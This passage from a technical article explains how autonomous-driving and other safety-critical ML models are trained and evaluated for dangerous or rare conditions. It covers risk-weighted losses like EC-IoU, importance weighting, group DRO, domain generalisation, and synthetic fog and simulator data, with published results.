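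| Box | IoU | EC-IoU, α = 2 | EC-IoU, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre too near | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 1 metre too far | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

The loss is 1 − EC-IoU, so the far box incurs the larger penalty.

In 2024 the team continued training PGD on KITTI, another public driving data set, and reported the best of ten runs. For cars, average precision with EC-IoU as the matching rule rose from 14.48 to 18.45. Most of the gain came from the extra training, since training with the ordinary IoU loss reached 17.95. For pedestrians, the score fell from 5.59 to 5.26. Liao and colleagues suspect this is because the data contain far fewer pedestrians than cars, and few of those pedestrians are close.

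The 2026 experiments on nuScenes are better controlled, with results averaged over three runs and the same amount of extra training for both losses. With α = 4, NDS-USC rose slightly for both models, from 64.19 to 65.36 for PGD and from 64.10 to 64.79 for PETR, a newer design. Ordinary average precision also improved slightly.

EC-IoU made more difference when used to evaluate detectors. Researchers recorded traffic at a junction near Munich with sensors on a car and at the roadside. Under ordinary IoU from the car's viewpoint, a detector that used lidar from both the car and the roadside scored 67.5, while one that used only the car's lidar scored 57.0. Under EC-IoU, they scored 55.8 and 55.1. The combined detector lost nearly all of its advantage because it tended to place boxes slightly too far from the car.

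### A 30% lower collision rate

In the 2026 paper, Liao and colleagues added the EC-IoU loss to the detection part of SparseDrive, a model that goes from camera images to a planned path and learns detection, tracking, prediction and planning together. They changed nothing else, and averaged the results over ten training runs for each version.

| | Ordinary loss | EC-IoU, α = 2 | EC-IoU, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
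| Collision rate | 0.111% | 0.086% | 0.078% |
| Detection score (NDS) | 52.43 | 51.68 | 51.46 |
| Tracking accuracy | 36.97 | 36.47 | 36.23 |
| Distance from the human driver's path | 0.59 m | 0.60 m | 0.60 m |

The collision rate fell by 29.7%, or 0.033 percentage points. The nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 frames, so the number of colliding paths fell from roughly seven to five. Averaging ten runs reduces some of the effect of luck in training, but all ten used the same few dangerous scenes.

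The baseline is also rather weak. In the original *SparseDrive* paper, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024) reported a collision rate of 0.08% for the small version of their model, about the same as the best result with EC-IoU. They had lowered it from 0.12% by making the planner reject paths that cross another vehicle's predicted path.

Detection and tracking got slightly worse in SparseDrive, unlike in the experiments with PGD and PETR. Weighting usually has this effect, because a model of limited capacity that is trained to focus on one kind of error has less capacity left for the others. A team needs to know which errors become more common. The declines in SparseDrive are small, but they could all be for one type of object, as with the pedestrians in KITTI.

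### Weights for whole situations

EC-IoU accounts for which side of an object matters, but not for which objects matter. It scales the weights so that every object has a weight of 1 at its centre, whether the object is a truck in the car's lane or one parked behind a fence. The weights do not depend on speed either. Liao and colleagues list time to collision, road layout and the intentions of other drivers as future additions.

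Ning, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *STRAP*, do include motion. Their model predicts where a vehicle on a motorway will be over the next five seconds. For every training example they calculate two risks. Rₛ is high when other vehicles are close, and Rₒ is high when the vehicles are about to come close. The whole loss for that example is then multiplied by

γ = max[exp(Rₛ + Rₒ) − β, 1],

where β is a constant that the designers choose. Quiet traffic keeps a weight of 1. If β is 1, for illustration, a total risk of 2 gives a weight of 6.4, and a total risk of 4 gives 54. A few crowded scenes could therefore dominate the training. Average errors were 4.8% lower than those of earlier methods on one data set and 31.2% lower on another. The model also receives the risks as inputs, so these figures do not show how much the loss contributed.

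Another option is to train the model to predict danger. *SafeDrive* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) trains a planner to estimate, for every candidate path, the probability of avoiding each nearby road user at each moment, and of staying on the drivable area. Errors in these estimates are added to the loss as extra terms. On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, the chosen path led to a collision in 61 of 12,146 scenes. Engineers can also use the estimates to see which road user the model rated as dangerous and when, which they can't learn from a weight in the loss. But the designers still have to decide how much each term counts.

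### The designer's guess

All these methods depend on someone's idea of which errors are dangerous, and a sensible idea can be wrong. In an earlier study cited in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025), weighting errors by speed did not improve the correlation with successful driving, even though errors at high speed ought to matter more. The 2025 paper instead weighted errors by the model's own uncertainty, which raised the correlation by 13% in simulation. Such weights require no assumption about which errors are dangerous, but they would miss errors that the model makes with confidence.

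The stop-sign detector shows how easy it is to choose a bad weight. A designer might multiply the loss in each frame by the car's braking distance divided by its distance from the sign. In the two situations from the braking example, the weights would be about 0.23 and 1.1, so the dangerous miss would count nearly five times as much. But the weight keeps growing as the car approaches, and on the slippery road it reaches 3.3 at 20 metres, when the car can no longer stop in time. The formula therefore gives less weight to the frames that matter most, those just before the ratio reaches 1, than to frames in which it is already too late. It also needs the speed and grip for every frame, which may differ between the car that recorded the data and the car that will use the detector.

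The rule that near errors are safer than far ones also has exceptions, because needless braking is dangerous on a busy motorway. Liao and colleagues (2022) mention a subtler problem but leave it aside. The car estimates other vehicles' speeds from their successive positions. If the box around the vehicle ahead is a metre too near in one frame and correct in the next, half a second later, that vehicle seems to be pulling away 2 m/s faster than it is, and the planner may follow too closely.

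Engineers can set the error weights less arbitrarily by deriving them from the hazard analysis that produced the safety requirements. They can also repeat the training with different weights, as Liao and colleagues did with two values of α, to see whether the benefit depends on one setting. They should keep the weighted score out of the acceptance test, because a test that uses the same formula as the loss will not reveal a mistake in that formula.

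### Simulated collisions as a proxy

Nobody has to guess whether a collision is bad, but the SparseDrive collision rates come from an *open-loop* test. The model plans a path of a few seconds from a recorded frame, and a program checks whether that path would hit anything in the recording. The car never follows the path, so the model doesn't have to deal with the consequences of its own earlier mistakes. In a *closed-loop* test, the simulated car carries out each plan, and the next image depends on where the car ends up.

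Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give very different impressions. NeuroNCAP is a closed-loop test that puts planners on a collision course in realistic reconstructions of nuScenes scenes. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) reports that SparseDrive collided in 52.7% of NeuroNCAP runs. This is compatible with the 0.1% open-loop rate because NeuroNCAP consists of emergencies and ordinary recordings contain hardly any, but it makes the open-loop rate a poor guide to what the model does in an emergency. Liao and colleagues report no closed-loop test of their version. Open-loop improvements may not carry over to closed-loop tests either. When Theocharous and colleagues retrained UniAD, another planner, its open-loop results improved substantially and its closed-loop results only modestly.

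Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for eight planners. The open-loop collision score had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with the closed-loop driving score, compared with 0.83 for a measure of the car's progress. All eight collision scores lay between 97.8 and 99.5, a narrow range that makes a correlation hard to detect. SafeDrive had the best open-loop safety scores but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but they also say that slow driving is reported separately under the scoring rules used for these results, so the explanation is uncertain.

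Even a closed-loop rate does not directly give a collision rate on real roads. Liao and colleagues estimate that roadside sensors could cut collisions at a junction with both human-driven and automated cars from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. The estimate assumes a correlation of −0.8 between detection scores and collisions, a value they chose with the parking simulation in mind. They acknowledge that the assumptions are strong. The formula also requires a measure of how much collision rates differ between better and worse detectors, but they use √5.48, which is how much the yearly count at one junction would vary by chance if the detectors stayed the same.

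## How should training treat conditions that are rare in the data?

Giving dangerous errors more weight does not help much with a condition that hardly appears in the data. Developers have three main ways to deal with such conditions: they can weight the examples so that the data match the operational profile, train for the condition in which the model does worst, or train several models and choose between them using data from the intended context.

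These approaches can lead to different models. Suppose 1% of the training frames show fog, but the car will work in a valley where 10% of frames do. Three imaginary stop-sign detectors miss the following shares of signs:

| Detector | Clear weather | Fog | Average over the data (1% fog) | Average in use (10% fog) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 40% | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| B | 3% | 10% | 3.1% | 3.7% |
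| C | 8% | 8% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

A has the lowest average over the data, B has the lowest average in the valley, and C does best in its worst condition.

### Matching the operational profile

*Importance weighting* multiplies the loss on each example by q/p, where q is the frequency of its condition in use and p is its frequency in the data. In the valley, a foggy frame gets a weight of 0.10/0.01 = 10 and a clear one 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. The weighted average over the data then equals the average expected in use, because p cancels:

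Σ p(c) × [q(c)/p(c)] × loss(c) = Σ q(c) × loss(c), summed over all conditions c.

This works only if every condition that occurs in use also occurs in the data, since p can't be zero. The recorded fog must also resemble the fog in the valley.

Weighting adds no new information about fog. The *effective sample size*, which Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, use to judge weighted data, measures the cost:

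ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

With 10,000 frames, 100 of them foggy, the effective sample size (ESS) is 5,500. If half of all driving were in fog, the weights would be 50 for foggy frames and about 0.5 for the rest, and the ESS would fall to about 400. A few unusual foggy frames could then strongly affect the result.

Deep networks pose another difficulty. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 small photographs of each. They weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other and trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). Early on, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled "dog". By the end, most weightings gave the same results as no weighting. Models with 17 different weightings agreed on 82% of labels on average, while models that differed only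 in their random seed agreed on 78%. (The first figure compares majority votes over nine seeds, which removes some of the noise.)

The mathematics of the loss explains why. Let m be the margin by which the score of the correct answer exceeds that of the wrong one. When m is large, the usual loss is close to e⁻ᵐ, and a weight w gives

w × e⁻ᵐ = e^−(m − ln w).

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 5.5 from the margin. A network that can fit every training example keeps increasing all the margins during training, so subtracting a fixed 5.5 matters less and less. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained this effect formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

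Byrd and Lipton found that an *L2 penalty*, which adds a multiple of the squared parameters to the loss and so discourages very large scores, restored part of the effect. Dropout, another common way to prevent overfitting, did not. Removing examples of one class also changed the predictions, but it can waste a lot of data. To raise the share of fog in the 10,000 frames from 1% to 10%, a team would have to discard 9,000 clear ones.

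Newer work confirms the main finding. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the image experiment and again found that weighting had an early effect that faded, and that an L2 penalty restored some of it. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain what happens before the effect fades. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it had made similar progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weighting changes the order of learning but not the final result.

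The weights can still matter in practice because many teams stop training early. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect took more than 100 epochs to settle in BERT, a language model that developers usually fine-tune for three or four. Weights also keep their effect in a model too simple to fit all the data. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies one such case, retraining only a network's last layer. A team can check its own detector's training loss on foggy frames. If the loss is already close to zero, a larger weight is unlikely to have much effect.

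### Training for the worst condition

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst-served group:

minimise over models h: max over groups g of [average loss of h on group g].

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give each group of training data a weight that changes during training. At each step, the algorithm multiplies a group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose clear weather and fog both start with a weight of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. With η = 1, the weight for fog rises to 0.73 after one step, and it keeps growing as long as fog has the larger loss. Developers need to know which training frames show fog, but not how common fog is.

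Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three data sets, each with a small group that contradicts a shortcut. In Waterbirds, the bird photographs described earlier, only 56 of 4,795 training images show water birds in front of land. In a set of celebrity portraits, 1,387 of 162,770 show blond men. In the third set, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the word "never" usually signals a contradiction. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, with ordinary training before the arrow and group DRO after it.

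| Training settings | Birds | Portraits | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings, until the model fits nearly all the training data | 60.0% → 76.9% | 41.1% → 41.1% | 65.7% → 66.4% |
| Much stronger L2 penalty | 21.3% → 84.6% | 37.8% → 86.7% | No benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7% → 86.0% | 25.0% → 88.3% | 66.0% → 77.7% |

Under the default settings, group DRO made little difference except on the birds. A model that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so group DRO has little left to reduce in the worst one. It became much more useful once a penalty or early stopping prevented a perfect fit. The penalty had to be 10,000 times the default for the birds and 1,000 times for the portraits. With ordinary training, the same settings greatly reduced the worst group's accuracy on the two image sets, because the model lost accuracy on the rare images first.

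When Sagawa and colleagues tuned all the methods over a wider range of settings, giving each group equal weight came close to group DRO on the birds (88.0% against 91.4%). On the sentence pairs, equal weighting reached 64.8%, below ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Average accuracy on the birds fell from 97.0% with ordinary training to 93.5% with group DRO.

Kumar's 2026 method, described earlier, also did better on the worst group of these bird photographs when it had group labels. The method is a different algorithm from group DRO, so this result is stronger evidence for using group labels than for using group DRO.

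### Contexts that are missing from the data

Both methods need examples of the rare condition. In *domain generalisation*, which is harder, a model trained on several contexts, or domains, has to work in a new one. For example, a team might train a model on images from wildlife cameras at three locations and test it on images from a fourth.

Researchers have proposed many algorithms for handling domains absent from the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight of them with ordinary training on seven image collections. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and repeated the whole study three times. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the unseen domains, and the best of the other methods averaged 67.2%. Group DRO averaged 65.5%, with most of the shortfall coming from one collection. This doesn't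 contradict Sagawa and colleagues' results, because their rare groups all appeared in the training data.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the strong performance of ordinary training to a larger network, varied alterations of the training images and careful tuning. Earlier papers had often compared new algorithms with weaker baselines.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, ran a similar comparison for models that combine inputs such as video and sound. After training 7,402 networks, they concluded that special methods bring only marginal improvements. That fits their results on sentiment analysis, where the best method reached 66.6% and ordinary training 65.6%, but the gains were larger on some other tasks. In diagnosing motor faults under new operating conditions, the best special method reached 78.2% and ordinary training 69.9%.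 In recognising kitchen activities from video and sound, the figures were 64.9% and 59.8%.

The harder problem for a developer is choosing a method. The method that did best on the kitchen videos did worst on the motors, below ordinary training. Every method did far worse on the motors than a model trained on data from the new conditions, which reached 99.9%. A factory that can record and label data from its own motors has much more to gain from doing so than from a better algorithm.

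Large pretrained models have raised scores on some of these benchmarks. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ordinary training averaged 85.7% in the 2020 study. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports 98.6% for a large version of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, both with ordinary training of a final layer and with a method that uses information about the domain. With one of the smaller models, the method that uses domain information still scored 1.4 points higher than ordinary training. The high scores may overstate how well these models handle new contexts, because *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that data leakage often compromises such tests. For example, if the pretraining data included sketches, a test on sketches doesn't measure performance in a new domain.

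### Choosing settings with data from the intended context

Ashmore and colleagues asked how the operating context should guide the tuning of hyperparameters. In the experiments above, the L2 penalty, the number of epochs, the weight for each condition and the step size of group DRO all affected performance in rare conditions. Developers often set each condition's weight to 1/frequency^γ and tune γ between 0 and 1. For a condition with a frequency of 1%, γ = 1 gives a weight of 100 and γ = ½ gives a weight of 10.

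An automatic search can tune all of these, but it needs a score that reflects the operating context. The developers could use the average error under the operational profile or the error in the worst condition. The accuracy of either estimate depends on their data.

| Data from the intended context | How to choose between candidates | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | Measure the errors in each condition | The examples are typical and numerous enough |
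| Inputs without labels | Weight the errors on existing data to match the new inputs | Similar inputs have the same labels in both contexts |
| None, but data from several other contexts | Hold out one whole context at a time | The new context resembles those held out |
| None | Use an ordinary validation score | The new context resembles the training data |

Labelled examples are the most reliable option, but a small set can mislead. Suppose 20 candidate models all miss 10% of signs in fog, and the team tests each on 100 foggy signs. If the models' errors are independent, the best one will appear to miss only about 5%.

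*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) objects that a team with labelled examples could often improve the model more by training on them than by using them this way. For a safety case, though, the team must keep some labelled data from the context out of training anyway, for the final test. With only a few hundred foggy signs, it seems sensible to try very few settings and keep most of the signs for training and the final test.

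Without labels, a team can use importance-weighted validation. *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for models that replace engineering simulations, gives the formula:

expected error in the new context = average over the old data of [β(x) × error on x],

where β(x) is the frequency of input x in the new context divided by its frequency in the old data. To estimate β, developers can train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it sees equal numbers of each and gives an input a probability c of being new, then β = c/(1 − c), so an input with c = 0.9 gets a weight of 9. The method fails if the two contexts label similar inputs differently, as hospitals may do with pneumonia. It also fails if the old data contain nothing like the new inputs.

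*Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization* (2026) also used unlabelled inputs from the target context, in a test where the old data had the wrong mix of classes for that context. Its method found better settings for the target context than a standard search did.

A team with no data from the intended context can choose settings by their accuracy on held-out contexts instead, but one test of this approach found no clear benefit. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) developed a selection rule on two image collections, fixed it, and then applied it to 14 new domains from two other collections. From 64 settings, the rule took the 16 with the best ordinary validation scores and chose the one with the highest and most even accuracy across held-out domains. Accuracy on the new domains was 0.1 percentage points higher than with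 ordinary validation (95% interval −0.7 to +1.0). The chosen settings did better than those picked by ordinary validation on the held-out domains in all 14 cases, but on the new domain in only five.

On this study's two development collections, the settings selected by ordinary validation had an average accuracy in the new domain only 0.9 points below the best of the 64. So selection without data from the target context can work.

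Lawal and colleagues tuned models that predict a quantity, such as the strength of concrete, together with an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time. On seven engineering data sets, improvements on the validation data carried over to new data of the same kind and to mildly shifted data, but under a severe shift, the correlation between improvements on the validation data and on the new data was only 0.04. In one type of model, tuning raised the share of true values inside the intervals from 8% to 48% on a data set about buildings. On a data set about ships, it lowered the share from 100% to 80%, although the original intervals were too wide to be useful.

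They also trained a model for an air-quality sensor on data from before December and used it through the winter. On held-out data from the earlier months, the intervals contained at least 93% of the true values. From December to March, one method's intervals contained only 69% to 74%, with no sign of this drop in the earlier validation data.

A team with no data from the new context can't tell whether its case is more like Zaveri's development collections or the winter sensor. Its choice of settings is therefore a guess, though it may be a good one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe the assumptions behind such choices as "untestable". When they chose settings using labelled images from the test domain, ordinary training improved by only about 2 points on average, but for wildlife cameras at a new location it improved from 47.2% to 52.7%.

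The results of Sagawa and colleagues also suggest a way to use a failed test to adjust the training, something for which the 2019 survey found no method. The team should compare the detector's accuracy on foggy training frames with its accuracy on new foggy frames. If it does well only on the training frames, it has overfitted the few foggy examples, and more fog data or a stronger penalty combined with group DRO may help. If it does badly on both, ordinary training has probably sacrificed accuracy in fog for accuracy in clear weather, and a larger weight on fog is worth trying. A single comparison can narrow down the possible causes but can't prove which one is responsible.

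### The average or the worst condition?

Even with perfect data, the team in the foggy valley would have to choose between B, which misses fewer signs overall, and C, which misses fewer in fog.

The argument for B is that safety targets usually limit the total number of accidents, and total harm depends on how often each condition occurs. If all misses are equally harmful, C does less harm than B only when more than 71% of frames are foggy. With 10% fog, C is justified only if a miss in fog is more than 22.5 times as harmful as one in clear weather. This reasoning assumes the engineers know the frequencies and the relative harm. If the winter is foggier than expected, they may choose the wrong detector. For example, A has a lower average miss rate than B when fog makes up less than 6.25% of frames, so a team that estimated 5% would choose A, which misses 40% of signs in fog.

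The case for C is that a model with a low average error can still fail often in the conditions a particular user faces. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example with two models. One has a 30% error rate in every domain, while the other has no errors in half of the domains and a 50% error rate in the rest. The second has the lower average, 25%, so ordinary training would produce it. A company that sells to many hospitals might prefer it too, but a hospital in one of the domains with the 50% error rate would get a model that is wrong half the time. Similarly, a car may drive through fog for its whole journey, and its error rate on that journey would then be the model's error rate in fog.

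Training for the worst group doesn't require knowing how often each group occurs, but it depends heavily on how the developers define the groups. If they include fog so dense that every detector misses 60% of signs, the worst-group loss is about the same for all detectors, and training does little to improve performance in other conditions. Very small groups are also a problem because a few unusual examples can influence the whole model. This can happen with the 56 training images of water birds on land, and most of the 1,728 combinations of weather, light and damage discussed earlier would have even fewer examples. Sagawa and colleagues mostly used four or six groups. They partly corrected for group size by adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant to tune. This raised the worst group's accuracy on the birds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but lowered the average from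 96.6% to 93.7%.

Engineers can also choose an approach between these extremes. If they believe that fog will make up between 5% and 30% of frames, they can minimise the highest average error within that range. This is 12.7% for A, 5.1% for B and 8% for C, so they would choose B. Alternatively, they can set a limit for each dangerous condition and minimise expected harm among the models that meet every limit. The second option suits a safety case better, because an assessor can check each limit separately, and a model that exceeds the fog limit is rejected even if the estimated frequencies are wrong. The limits have to come from the hazard analysis.

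## How are models trained for conditions that are dangerous or costly to record?

Dense fog at night takes a long time to record, and some events, such as a near collision, are too dangerous to stage. Developers fill these gaps with *synthetic data*, inputs that a program has altered or created. They can alter recorded images, generate new scenes with a learnt model, or train in a simulator. Relying less on real recordings lets them cover more conditions, but requires them to specify more of the operating context themselves.

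### Adding fog to a clear photograph

*Data augmentation* adds altered copies of existing examples to the training set. To blur an image, a program averages each pixel with its neighbours. The engineer chooses how far the blur extends, ideally from the camera's exposure time and the car's speed. To add fog, the program also needs the distance to everything in the picture. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, use a standard optical formula:

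foggy pixel = t × clear pixel + (1 − t) × A, where t = e^(−βd).

Here d is the distance to the object, A is the brightness of the fog itself, and β measures how strongly the fog scatters light. If visibility V means the distance at which 5% of a beam remains, as in the driving taxonomy described earlier, then β is about 3/V. A stop sign 80 metres away keeps about 20% of its contrast when visibility is 150 metres, and less than 1% when visibility is 50 metres.

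The engineer specifies the levels of visibility and how often each occurs. A separate network estimates d from the photograph, and the program estimates A from distant areas such as the sky. The detector then trains on the foggy image with the original photograph's labels. Reusing the labels saves a lot of work, but in dense fog they can include distant cars that are no longer visible, so the detector is trained to find cars it cannot see.

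Mohamed and Huang added fog to 270,000 images from Waymo's public driving data and trained detectors on either the clear or the foggy versions. The table gives mean average precision on synthetic fog and on 1,140 photographs of real fog.

| Training images | Synthetic fog, 150 m visibility | Real fog |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.264 | 0.065 |
| Fog, 150 m visibility | 0.319 | 0.063 |
| Fog, 50 to 300 m visibility | 0.319 | 0.059 |

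Training a detector on synthetic fog improved its score on synthetic fog by 21%, but on real fog it did slightly worse than a detector trained on clear images. The real photographs came from another data set, recorded in different places, so they differed in more than fog, and all the scores were low. Still, a team that tested only on its own synthetic fog would have reported a large improvement.

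Synthetic fog was a little more useful as preparation for training on real fog. Without this preparation, a detector trained on the real foggy images scored 0.255. Detectors trained first on Mohamed and Huang's fog scored lower under the default settings, but reached 0.257 and 0.261 when the team made the training steps ten times larger. The team chose that step size using results on the test images, so even this small gain is uncertain. An older set of only 7,481 synthetic images gave the best result in the comparison, 0.267. Yet when 22 volunteers compared fog from the two methods, they found Mohamed and Huang's more realistic 93% of the time.

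Rain and night are harder to calculate because they depend on light sources, reflections and materials, as *FlyAwareV2* (2025) explains for drone images. Generative image editors can add them from a written instruction. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) compared four such editors with two libraries of simple rules on 40 clear-day photographs. A jury of three AI models accepted 95% of the best editor's images and 26% of the best library's. It rejected that library's images almost always because they looked artificial, and rejected images from two of the editors mostly because the scene itself had changed. Such changes can make an image's label wrong, for example when an editor removes a stop sign while adding snow.

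The jury's verdict is also only a rough guide to realism. One juror accepted 99% of real bad-weather photographs but only 44% of altered ones, while the other two accepted far more of the altered photographs. Ruck and colleagues did not train a detector on the images.

### Scenes that nobody recorded

Generative models can also create whole scenes. In *The Waymo World Model*, Waymo (2026) describes a system built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. Engineers can describe the weather, time of day or an unusual object in words. They can also set the road layout, traffic signals and other road users, or choose how the car drives. The system produces matching camera images and lidar data (distance measurements made with lasers) for events such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Waymo wants to train its driving technology on rare cases in these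 worlds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). Waymo's account gives no figures for the effect on safety.

In the elephant example, the engineer's short prompt only names the animal, and the model supplies its gait and the way its skin reflects laser light. Waymo probably has few real lidar recordings of elephants to compare these with. A car that avoids generated elephants may have learnt to avoid elephants in general, or it may rely on a feature that only the generated ones share.

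Medical researchers have used real patients' data to test whether generated training images improve classifiers, with mixed results. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2023) describes a generator and a classifier trained on 201,055 chest X-rays from one source. Adding synthetic images to the training data raised the average AUC for five conditions by 5.2% on 17,723 real X-rays from another source, a larger gain than on X-rays from the original source. But *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which only one of eight mixtures of real and synthetic images did better than real images alone.

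*Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) reports that no generative method consistently beat ordinary augmentation for photographs of injuries. Many of the generated pictures lacked the dirt, poor light and awkward camera angles of a real emergency. Nobody had made sure that the generators reproduced these features of the operating context.

More detailed controls help only with the features they cover. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) describes a chest X-ray generator that accepts medical findings and the patient's sex, age and race or ethnicity, and uses it to make 565,154 demographically balanced synthetic studies. A hospital with an unusual X-ray machine would also need a control for the type of machine.

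*Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) describes the trade-off mathematically, with a bound that improves as synthetic data enlarge the training set and worsens as they differ more from real data. The generators in that study learnt only from the classifier's own training images, and ordinary augmentation often did as well as they did or better. Such a generator has no information about fog if the training images contain none.

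Generated images can also create a shortcut. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) warns that a classifier may learn traces of the generator instead of features of the tumour. Suppose a team generates all its images of stop signs in fog but uses real photographs for foggy scenes without signs. Any trace of the generator then predicts a stop sign, much as the hospital predicted pneumonia in the X-ray studies. The team can remove this shortcut by using the same proportion of generated images for foggy scenes with and without signs.

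### Runways in a flight simulator

A conventional simulator builds each scene from explicit models of shapes, light and sensors. The program stores the position of every object, so it can label the images automatically. But the engineer has to specify far more than a prompt. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) gives such a specification for a component that finds runways during landing. Its ODD places the aircraft between 280 and 6,000 metres from the runway threshold, within 3° of the centreline and on a descent path between 1.8° and 5.2°. It also limits the aircraft's attitude, allowing up to 30° of roll far from the runway but only 10° close to it.

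The team drew 30 random poses for each of about 980 runways and rendered them in three virtual globes and two flight simulators. The draws were uniform, so they cover the ODD evenly but don't follow the operational profile. Recorded flight paths could supply more typical approaches. About 110,000 of a possible 147,000 images remained, partly because the team rejected those where the aircraft was underground or the runway markings were missing. The programs placed the same runway corners a few metres apart, enough to make the labels unusable, so the team measured the corners separately in each program.

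Simulated images can partly make up for a condition missing from the real images. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports and 10,000 images of 199 airports made in the X-Plane flight simulator, half of them set at night. It tested detectors on real images from eight other airports, 200 by day and 200 by night. The scores are average precision, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

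| Training images | Real day | Real night |
|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Simulated, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both | 66.8 | 43.4 |

The night score nearly tripled without any real night images in training, though it stayed far below the day score. Some of the gain may come from the greater variety of airports. The study does not report a night score for a detector trained on simulated daytime images, which would be needed to separate this from the effect of darkness.

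### A new world for every attempt

*Domain randomisation* is a way of training in a simulator that is known to be inaccurate. Developers vary the simulator so widely that the real world should look to the model like one more variation. They proceed in four steps:

1. Choose the parameters to vary, such as lighting, camera position or friction.
2. Choose a range for each parameter and how often each value should occur.
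3. At the start of every episode (one attempt at the task), draw a value for each parameter and build that world.
4. Train one policy, the function that chooses actions, on the episodes from all the worlds.

In symbols, training looks for the policy f that minimises

average over worlds ξ of [average loss of f in world ξ].

The ranges should be wide enough to include the real conditions. Developers also have to choose carefully what to vary, because a model learns to ignore features that change independently of the right answer. A stop-sign detector should learn to ignore the background, so developers can randomise it, but randomising the sign's colour would teach the detector to ignore red, which is a useful clue.

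The method became known in robotics. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a 2017 detector that was trained only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and that located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. A year later, researchers working on a four-legged robot found that varying the simulated physics was not enough. They first had to improve the simulator's model of the robot's motors, then randomised only what remained uncertain.

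In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the contribution of each parameter in more than 10,000 trials on real robots. They used 100 simulated demonstrations for each task and setting to train a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of two robot arms. The table shows the model's average success over five tasks, such as stacking bowls. The simulated tests also included conditions absent from training.

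| Varied in training | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 7% |
| Distracting objects | 22% | 8% |
| Lighting | 26% | 13% |
| Background | 27% | 15% |
| Camera position | 33% | 21% |
| Table height | 39% | 27% |
| All five | 53% | 38% |

Changes in geometry helped more than changes in appearance. Varying the camera position in every frame, instead of once per episode, added another 3 to 8 percentage points on the real robot. Results differed greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. With all five parameters varied, the model stacked bowls in 65% of simulated and 63% of real attempts, but it succeeded at a task with a hammer in 49% of simulated and 11.5% of real attempts. The team needed real trials to learn that the simulator was a good guide to real performance for stacking bowls but not for the hammer task.

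There is less evidence on how wide the ranges should be. In *AffordSim* (2026), a robot had to pick up a banana that could lie anywhere within a 10-centimetre window. The best model succeeded in 30%, 50% and 40% of trials when trained with windows of 10, 20 and 30 centimetres, respectively. A training range somewhat wider than the test range may therefore help, but each figure is based on only ten trials, and the wider windows also had more demonstrations.

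### When the simulator replaces the data set

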